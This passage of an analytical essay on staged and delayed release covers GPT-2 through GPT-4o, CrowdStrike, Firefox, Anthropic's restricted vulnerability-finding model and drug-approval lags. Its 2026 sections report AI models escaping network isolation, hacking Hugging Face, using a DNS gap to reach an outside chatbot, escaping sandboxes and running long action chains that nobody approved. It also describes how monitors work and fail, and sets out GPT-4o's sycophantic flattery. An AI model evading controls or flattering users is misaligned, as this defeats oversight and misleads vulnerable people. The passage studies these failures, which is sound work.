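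| August | 774 million | 6.72 | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Some had released larger models |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the larger versions before their public release. The last two scores were so close that OpenAI became more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another of these institutions, trained GPT-2 further on writings from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for them. OpenAI knew this when it published the full model.

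The delay also gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text, with limited success. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full model's output. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 had written one article in every 100, only about 16% of the flagged articles would be GPT-2's. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It published the detector even though this could help people learn to evade it.

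OpenAI watched online forums for signs that people were misusing the smaller versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) reports that some people discussed misuse but showed little technical skill and had mostly lost interest by May. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

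OpenAI would have seen that result whether the delay had held back a flood of fake news or hardly anyone wanted to use GPT-2 for propaganda. The months after November are more informative, because any danger that the delay had only postponed should have appeared then. No wave of GPT-2 propaganda came to light. Even in May 2024, when OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its far stronger models, it said the operations did not seem to have gained a much larger audience by using them.

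This is only modest evidence that the danger was small, because misuse can be hard to notice. In October 2019, before OpenAI had released the largest version of GPT-2, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used the model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments, and then told officials what he had done. In a test, people could not distinguish them from comments by humans, and monitoring hacker forums would not have revealed them.

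The delay was also effectively shorter than OpenAI's schedule suggests, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI's last two and a half months of waiting could therefore do little to stop a determined propagandist. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research and had to start creating them. Users lost little by the delay because they already had the smaller versions, and by July one developer had used GPT-2 to build a tool for completing computer code.

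### Access through a paid interface

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, its next and much larger model. From June 2020, it let selected customers pay to send text to the model on its own computers and get text back. OpenAI could monitor their use and end their access, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021.

In 2022, OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3. Its early precautions had focused on misleading political content, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. Giving a limited number of people monitored access showed OpenAI that it had been worrying about the wrong things, which is a clearer result than any from the GPT-2 delay.

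A staged release of this kind fails if the weights leak. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### The months before GPT-4

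OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the meantime, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behavior, and the company retrained the model in response. OpenAI's safety report includes answers from before and after this work. In one example, the early version suggested ways to kill many people on a tiny budget, and the released version refused. OpenAI also added training examples to make the model better at refusing requests for help with dangerous chemicals.

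These before-and-after answers are good evidence that OpenAI used the time to change the model. The best-known figure is weaker evidence. OpenAI said GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content, but this compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra months. Users could also still get around many of the refusals with cleverly worded prompts.

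Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released the model, and gradually gave access to people on a waiting list. In long conversations, the chatbot threatened some users and professed love to a *New York Times* columnist. Within ten days, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. Months of expert testing had not prevented this failure, probably because few testers chatted with the model for hours as ordinary users did.

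OpenAI also hired forecasters to estimate how its choices might affect competition between AI developers. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months to release the model would slow this competition, but OpenAI released it without the extra delay.

Developers usually choose their own outside testers, who may fear losing early access if they publish embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral board decide who gets to examine a model during a staged release. The board could also add testers with different views if a company's usual testers all thought alike.

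### The update that passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI sent ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o, then its main model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

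OpenAI had tested the update first. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the automated tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. The company had no release test for flattery, so it had to weigh their unease against the favorable results, and it decided to release the update.

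The trial with users was almost certain to favor the update, because it judged the model by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had partly trained it on. Such ratings can reward agreeable answers. A month-long trial would probably have produced the same result with more confidence. In the rule for when delay is worthwhile, *s*, the chance that the delay reveals the defect, was close to zero, and extra time would not have raised it much.

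OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to let problems with a model's personality block a launch, even when the measurements look good, and to consider an extra trial with volunteers who want to give direct feedback. The trial may be the most useful of these ideas, because users noticed the flattery within two days, and a few thousand volunteers answering open questions might have caught it before hundreds of millions of people got the update.

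### Ordinary software

CrowdStrike made the opposite mistake on July 19, 2024, when it released a faulty update to its security software. The software receives frequent small updates that describe new kinds of attack. This one required 21 items of data, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows computers that received the update crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many could not restart until a technician repaired them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and the insurer Parametrix estimated Fortune 500 companies' direct losses at $5.4 billion.

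CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. The small updates skipped these stages, and the automatic check they went through was faulty. If the company had sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other customers would have gone without protection against the newest attacks for that hour, which is a minor drawback. CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages too.

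Studies of release speed don't support the conclusion that software companies should release less often. In 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version of its Firefox browser every six weeks instead of every year or more. Khomh and colleagues (2012) compared versions from before and after the change. With the faster schedule, users did not run into significantly more bugs after a release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the browser tended to crash sooner after people opened it.

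Even with frequent releases, each change to Firefox still passed through two groups of volunteers, for six weeks each, before it reached everyone. Mozilla had shortened the time between versions but not the time between writing a change and releasing it to the public. The study is therefore evidence for small, frequent releases that go through stages, but it provides little evidence about releases without stages.

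DORA, a research program that Google owns, has surveyed software professionals about their releases for more than a decade. In 2019, the fastest teams released changes several times a day and said that at most 15% of these caused a failure. The slowest teams released at most once a month and said that 46% to 60% of their changes did. DORA attributes the difference to small changes being easier to check and undo. But teams report their own results, and a skilled team with good automatic tests will probably be both faster and safer, so the survey can't show that a less skilled team would improve by releasing more often. Faster groups also don't always report fewer failures. In 2024, the second-fastest group reported a failure rate of 20%, twice that of the third-fastest.

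In the same surveys, heavier use of AI for programming is associated with less stable software. DORA suspects that AI makes it easy to write a lot of code at once, so each release contains more changes. If so, a team's releases could become less safe even if the team releases no more often than before.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

Until recently, AI developers mostly delayed the public release of a finished model. In 2026, OpenAI's models began causing serious accidents before anyone outside the company could use them.

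In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A longer wait before public release would not have prevented it.

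OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model tries tasks and is scored on the results. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives as a second reason that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for protections at that level during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

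OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems more strictly and to extend automatic monitoring to more of them. If the monitoring raised an alarm, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was false. OpenAI said monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Part of the system reads a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing.

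The new arrangements first failed seriously on September 20, when a model in training found a gap in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

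Detection had improved since July, when OpenAI began its response only the day after the breakdown of an internal service that the models were abusing. But the decision to stop still took well over the 30 minutes set in the August rules. In November, OpenAI announced a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That will help only if someone gives the order promptly, and in September most of the delay seems to have come before the order.

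These pauses applied to training, and OpenAI kept deploying models to the public. By September 11, between the two pauses, it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and use was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI's *Safety* page lists announcements of GPT-6.1 Terra in late October and GPT-6 Cyber in early November. The pauses may have delayed later models by a few weeks, but they don't show whether slower deployment reduces accidents.

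On October 23, OpenAI said that it no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any such training. It described a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal.

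OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before each move to the next:

- **Research.** The model works in isolation, because OpenAI doesn't yet trust its behavior.
- **Use by staff.** The model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model behaves.
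- **Public release.** OpenAI tests the model further, brings in outside testers for the most capable ones, and reviews any alarms from the time when only staff had it.

If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training the model or withhold it. The company makes these decisions itself, and a committee of its board oversees them.

The staff stage had already exposed failures that earlier tests missed. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes giving some employees a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. Each of the model's steps could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

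Employees don't represent the public well, though. Their use can show how a model handles source code and company files, but few of them will turn to it for comfort during a mental breakdown. Releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o to staff first would probably not have exposed the problem either.

### Why AI has no accident rate

None of this establishes whether AI models have become safer per use, because nobody outside the companies can calculate an accident rate.

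The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, relies mostly on news stories. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Over about the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled from 100 million to 300 million. The resulting fall of almost half in incidents per ChatGPT user is meaningless, because many of the incidents, such as fake videos, had nothing to do with ChatGPT, and the total depends on what journalists find newsworthy. An entry can also cover anything from a single wrongful arrest to a fault that affected millions of people.

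The right measure of exposure is also unclear. One mile of city driving is roughly comparable to another, but a conversation with a chatbot may be about a recipe or a suicide plan, and an AI agent may take thousands of actions in response to one request. Companies know the total numbers of conversations and agent actions but rarely publish them in a form that outsiders can match with harms.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people a week. The estimate measures how many users were in distress, but it doesn't show how many of them the model helped or harmed, or how many would have been just as distressed without it.

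Incident collections can still show what kinds of failure occur and whether an old one has returned after it was supposedly fixed. A developer can turn a reported failure into a test for its next model. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, which should reveal some cases that never reach the news. But like the federal rules on self-driving car crashes, the law will produce incident counts without measuring how much the technology is used.

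Developers could measure the rate of a defined harm during a staged release by randomly assigning users to the old or new model, as car companies could with software updates. Outside reviewers who didn't know which model was which would count cases of that harm per million conversations in each group. OpenAI already had two groups to compare when it tested the GPT-4o update, but it looked at how much users liked the answers.

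## Restricted release of AI models that find software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic held back an AI model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. Criminals could have used it to break into computers around the world, so Anthropic gave it to selected defenders first.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets outsiders do something they shouldn't, such as read private files or take over the computer. A model that finds such mistakes is useful to both sides, because the search is the same whether somebody wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. But an attacker may need only one good flaw, while defenders have to get a repair to everyone who runs the program:

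1. Somebody finds the flaw.
2. An expert verifies that it is real and judges how serious it is.
3. The finder discloses it privately to the people who maintain the software.
4. The maintainers write and release a patch, which is a change that removes the flaw.
5. Users install the patch.

AI has made finding software flaws much faster, but most of the other steps still depend on people. By convention, people who find a flaw publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to install the patch. Slow installation has become more dangerous, because attackers learn where to look from published flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model turned one published flaw in Windows into a working attack in 31 minutes.

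### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, and said it had no plans to offer it to the public. Only members of Project Glasswing could use it. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Many had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic promised members up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that protect open-source software, which anyone may copy and change and volunteers often maintain.

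OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019 had been largely hypothetical, but Anthropic had test results. Willison quotes one in which its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

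### Thousands of flaws, hundreds of patches

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

The partners mostly kept details of the flaws in their own software private. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published figures for each stage. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By May 22, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62%). Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and 75 of those had been patched.

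Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May totals for flaws of every grade, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest ones.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patch widely installed | unknown | unknown |

Human review is one bottleneck. By November, the outside firms had checked only 17% of the possible flaws. They had confirmed 6,009, but 1,862 reports had reached maintainers after this check. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the rest. It sent another 3,225 reports without an independent check, sometimes at maintainers' request. This got the reports out sooner but left maintainers to do the checking.

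Maintainers were already overloaded. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Between May and November, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take almost four years, although some of those reports are probably wrong and maintainers will choose not to fix others. AI can write patches, but somebody has to check them, because they can introduce new flaws.

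Companies repaired their own code much faster, since they didn't have to persuade a busy volunteer to act. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with a tool that ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could use. Large software makers also seem to have sped up. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organizations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies often announce a flaw when they release its patch, so they were probably repairing many more, though other new AI models may have contributed to the increase.

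### A dispute over the count

In November, the security company VulnCheck judged the results far more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, and only 15 new fixes since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) replies that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, and that maintainers have released patches for 629 reported flaws. Those 629 are still only 12% of the flaws reported.

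The ledger contains more than 1,600 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as flaws that Anthropic itself had listed twice. VulnCheck also cites these duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but by that definition they are evidence of poor record-keeping rather than of lost time.

VulnCheck's doubts about the share of findings that are real, which Anthropic now puts at 94%, are better supported. That figure covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes flaws that were already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data between computers, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Results from one project can't be generalized to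 hundreds, but they show how much work a list of possible flaws can create for maintainers.

### Wider access

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A week later, the partners could switch to Claude Mythos 5, a cheaper successor.

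Since August 21, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions, so it is harder to misuse. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) also announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software.

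In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who pass its vetting. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of 50 simulated hacking tasks. At the most restricted level, which is for defensive work, Anthropic's safeguards blocked 46 of the tasks. At the next level, for teams with permission to test a system by attacking it, the safeguards blocked none. Safety at the higher levels therefore depends on how well Anthropic vets the people it admits.

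Anthropic also gave a new total of at least 129,000 verified flaws that Glasswing found from April to July, plus 5,500 from open-source scanning through October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were of high or critical severity. The total comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The total doesn't measure how many verified flaws the partners repaired.

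The latest version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it was less likely to escape from isolated test systems, which mattered because earlier Claude models had broken into real companies' computers during tests.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have similar models within six to 12 months. OpenAI already had one, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it completed 71.4% of the expert-level security tasks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. On May 13, the security expert Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026)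 that GPT-5.5 was generally available and that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from its user.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but separate AI systems check users' requests and route those about hacking to a weaker model. Anthropic says outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around these safeguards without finding one, although AISI made progress toward one in a short test. Days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 two weeks after the controls began.

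Safeguards offer much less protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download the model and remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November. However, AISI cautioned that its results couldn't be used to predict how soon others would match such a big jump.

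Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the closest downloadable model that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested in the summer. The test included a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

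| Model | How people could get it | Time since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Public service with safeguards | About 5 weeks at most |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public service with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| Kimi K3, a weaker model | Download | About 16 weeks |

Moonshot then removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by November 4. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company didn't want its published weights to push hacking ability beyond what already existed. Defenders may therefore have more time than AISI's gap, but only while every leading developer of downloadable models shows similar restraint.

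The nine weeks between April 7 and the release of Fable 5 were long enough to repair a single flaw. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on April 7 and patched it in two weeks, the average time, would have left users seven weeks to install the patch. The true average is probably longer, because in May Anthropic could measure the patching time only for flaws that maintainers had already patched.

On November 2, 30 weeks after the announcement, 88% of the thousands of reported open-source flaws still had no known patch, though Anthropic had reported many of them only recently. At 23 patches a week, another nine weeks of restricted access would have allowed time for about 200 more. Paying more people to check and repair flaws would probably have helped more than extending the delay.

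The delay probably did little harm to ordinary users. They waited nine weeks for a model that was better at programming and research, and could use GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model in the meantime.

### Attacks since September

Attacks have increased despite the delay. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

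This rise doesn't prove that Glasswing failed, because restricting Mythos Preview couldn't stop people from using other models, some of which are very cheap. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable downloadable model. The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many victims may have lacked basic protections, in which case finding new flaws in major software would not have saved them.

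The figures also can't show what would have happened without the delay. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, the rise might have started in the spring and been much larger, or it might have been about the same, because GPT-5.5 was available within weeks. Breach reports are a rough measure of attacks, because one break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

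VulnCheck's data are more specific but still ambiguous. By November, VulnCheck had identified 442 published flaws that Anthropic had found, and attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck concludes that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic had implied. But attackers would also have exploited few of them if the head start had succeeded, because most users would already have patched their software.

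Researchers could learn more by comparing similar programs that partners scanned at different times. If early scanning helped, attackers should have found fewer previously unknown flaws to exploit in the programs that partners scanned first. Researchers could start with the groups that joined in April and June, but Anthropic chose some of the most important software first, and attackers probably prefer those targets too.

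### Who got the model first

Anthropic's selection of partners gave some of the world's richest companies a security advantage over smaller competitors, which had to use weaker models or wait. The best defense is that billions of people use the large companies' software, so one repair by Apple or Microsoft can protect far more people than a repair by a small firm. This justifies giving them priority for a few weeks, but it is a weaker reason for making other defenders wait until August or October, by which time Anthropic's competitors had been selling similar models for months.

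Anthropic also had a commercial reason to advertise how dangerous its model was, because it planned to charge partners five times the price of Opus 4.6 for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail. Anthropic had already explained in May that publishing details before users had installed patches would put them at risk. It has since published more about individual open-source flaws, but outsiders still can't check the much larger total from partners.

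The AISI tests are better evidence that the danger was real, because AISI doesn't sell the model. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, so it also benefits from the attention. Neither company's motives show whether the delay helped.

Small open-source projects have the strongest complaint. Anthropic's original $100 million in credits covered the use of its model, while it gave only $4 million in cash to open-source groups. The $35 million fund announced in August also consists of credits. Credits can help maintainers find and patch flaws, but they don't pay volunteers for the time they spend reading reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said in the spring that he was spending hours a day on security reports, many of them very good. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many.

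Maintainers of open-source projects can now decline Anthropic's scanning service, but the flaws remain and attackers can still scan for them. Sending maintainers fewer and better reports may be more useful. Cornelißen's small scanning service checks every finding and gives maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has an interest in recommending this approach, and the projects it scans may be easier to repair, but the result fits Anthropic's admission that human checking limits progress.

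### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or explain the methods. The companies told the US government first and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

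In this case, a fix already exists, because the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards earlier, in the first half of 2027. On December 2, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

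The purpose of this delay is therefore much easier to state. A government can estimate how many important systems still use the old cryptography, whereas Glasswing's partners can't know how many flaws they have yet to find. The companies could wait to publish their methods until enough of those systems had switched, rather than choosing a date in advance. The switch might still take years, because some equipment is hard to update and two systems that communicate often have to change together.

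The companies may not have that long. Two of them found weaknesses at around the same time, so others with similar models may be able to find them too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

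The delay may also do little to protect messages that people have already sent. If the weaknesses affect message encryption, a spy who has stored old encrypted messages could read them after learning the method, even if everyone had switched to the new standards by then.

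## Whether delay moves risk to other people and places

When a country or company delays a product, the harm may fall instead on patients abroad, on people who keep using an older product, or on outsiders affected by the developer's own tests. Delay can still be worthwhile in these cases, but the world as a whole benefits only to the extent that delay prevents harm rather than moving it.

### Patients abroad

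New drugs seem to be safer for Americans when patients abroad have used them first. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) covers drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004 and counts reports of serious reactions in the two years after approval. The longer a drug had been on sale abroad before it reached Americans, the fewer reports it had. Olson notes that longer trials may not provide the same information, because doctors often discover dangerous combinations with other drugs and risks to children and old people only once a drug is in wide use.

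Yet drugs that companies launched first in the United States also had fewer serious reports than drugs they launched first abroad. The estimates imply a difference of roughly 40%, assuming the model is the usual kind for count data.

Both results can hold because Olson's model separates the place of first launch from the length of the lag. A drug that starts in the United States has a lag of zero, so the model in effect compares it with a drug that went on sale abroad only shortly before, and neither has much of a foreign record. Olson suggests that companies may bring their strongest applications to the United States first, in ways that the data don't show. A drug that arrives after several years abroad may have been riskier to begin with, but by then foreign doctors have found many of its dangers.

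This would also explain why Grabowski and Wang found no clear difference when they asked only whether a drug had launched abroad first. That group combines drugs that arrived a month late with those that arrived ten years late. Olson also checked whether the drugs launched first in America were close copies of familiar ones, which would tend to be safe. The difference was about the same for novel drugs as for the others.

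Companies' choices could also move risk abroad. Olson mentions that the threat of lawsuits makes an American launch more expensive, so a company with doubts about a drug has a reason to launch it elsewhere first. If many companies do this, the drugs that foreign patients get early will also be the riskier ones.

The reports could overstate or understate the benefit to Americans. The FDA particularly encourages doctors to report unexpected reactions, so a drug with well-known dangers may produce fewer reports even if it hurts just as many people. But the study also leaves out drugs that the FDA never approved. If some of them failed to win approval because they harmed patients abroad, Americans avoided their side effects.

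Olson's results also can't show how much total harm fell, because they cover Americans and not the people who took the drugs before them. The change in total harm depends on how doctors discover a danger. Suppose a drug harms 1 patient in 5,000, and two countries would each treat 100,000 people a year. The second country can launch the drug at the same time as the first or wait until the danger is known. Once doctors know about the danger, they can prevent the harm.

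| How doctors recognize the danger | Harmed if both launch at once | Harmed if the second country waits |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 cases in total | 10 in each country | 20 in the first, none in the second |
| After two years, however many cases there are | 40 in each country | 40 in the first, none in the second |

In the first row, delay moves all of the second country's harm to the first. If both countries had launched together, there would have been twice as many patients and doctors would have recognized the danger in half the time, so ten more people are hurt in the first country because the second waited. In the second row, delay prevents the second country's harm without adding any to the first. Sudden liver failure, which doctors can recognize from a few cases, is closer to the first row. A hip implant that wears out after several years is closer to the second, so the American delay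 did not necessarily make things worse for Europeans who received such devices earlier.

If two countries each wait for the other to go first, they only postpone the harm. Delay can make everyone safer only if fewer people use the product first, doctors watch those people more closely, or the company uses the time for better tests.

As the American drug lag reversed, more new drugs were used first in the United States. *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009) cites figures showing that new drugs launched first in the European Union fell from 260 in 1982–1992 to 151 in 1993–2003, while those launched first in the United States rose from 44 to 156. Olson estimates that shorter FDA reviews made a first launch in the United States 14% more likely, and that other changes related to the 1992 user-fee law had a larger effect.

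More than half of new drugs now go on sale first in the United States, and these drugs reach other countries about a year later on average, according to ASPE, a policy research office in the US health department. Much of the early experience that other countries use therefore comes from American patients.

### Japan's long wait

Japan has relied heavily on other countries' experience. *Analysis of pharmaceutical safety-related regulatory actions in Japan* (Yamada, Kusama and colleagues, 2010) counted the safety notices that the regulator issued within three years about each of 135 drugs approved in Japan from 2000 to 2005. Drugs with a longer lag behind their launch abroad had fewer notices, while the number of patients in the trials made no clear difference. According to *Drug safety and pharmaceutical regulation in the age of global development* (Ono, 2020), drugs that arrived more than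 six years late had about a quarter as many notices as comparable drugs that arrived sooner.

*Analysis of Safety-Related Regulatory Actions for New Drugs in Japan* (Fujikawa and Ono, 2017) found a similar pattern among 338 drugs approved from 2004 to 2014. These drugs reached Japan an average of almost six years after their first launch anywhere. Each additional year of lag was associated with a roughly 10% lower risk of a first safety notice. As in the earlier study, the length of the regulator's review made no clear difference.

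Safety notices don't measure injuries, though. If American doctors have already discovered a reaction, the first Japanese label can warn about it, and the regulator doesn't need to issue a notice later. That warning makes patients safer only if their doctors act on it. Fujikawa and Ono also caution that they found associations, not causes.

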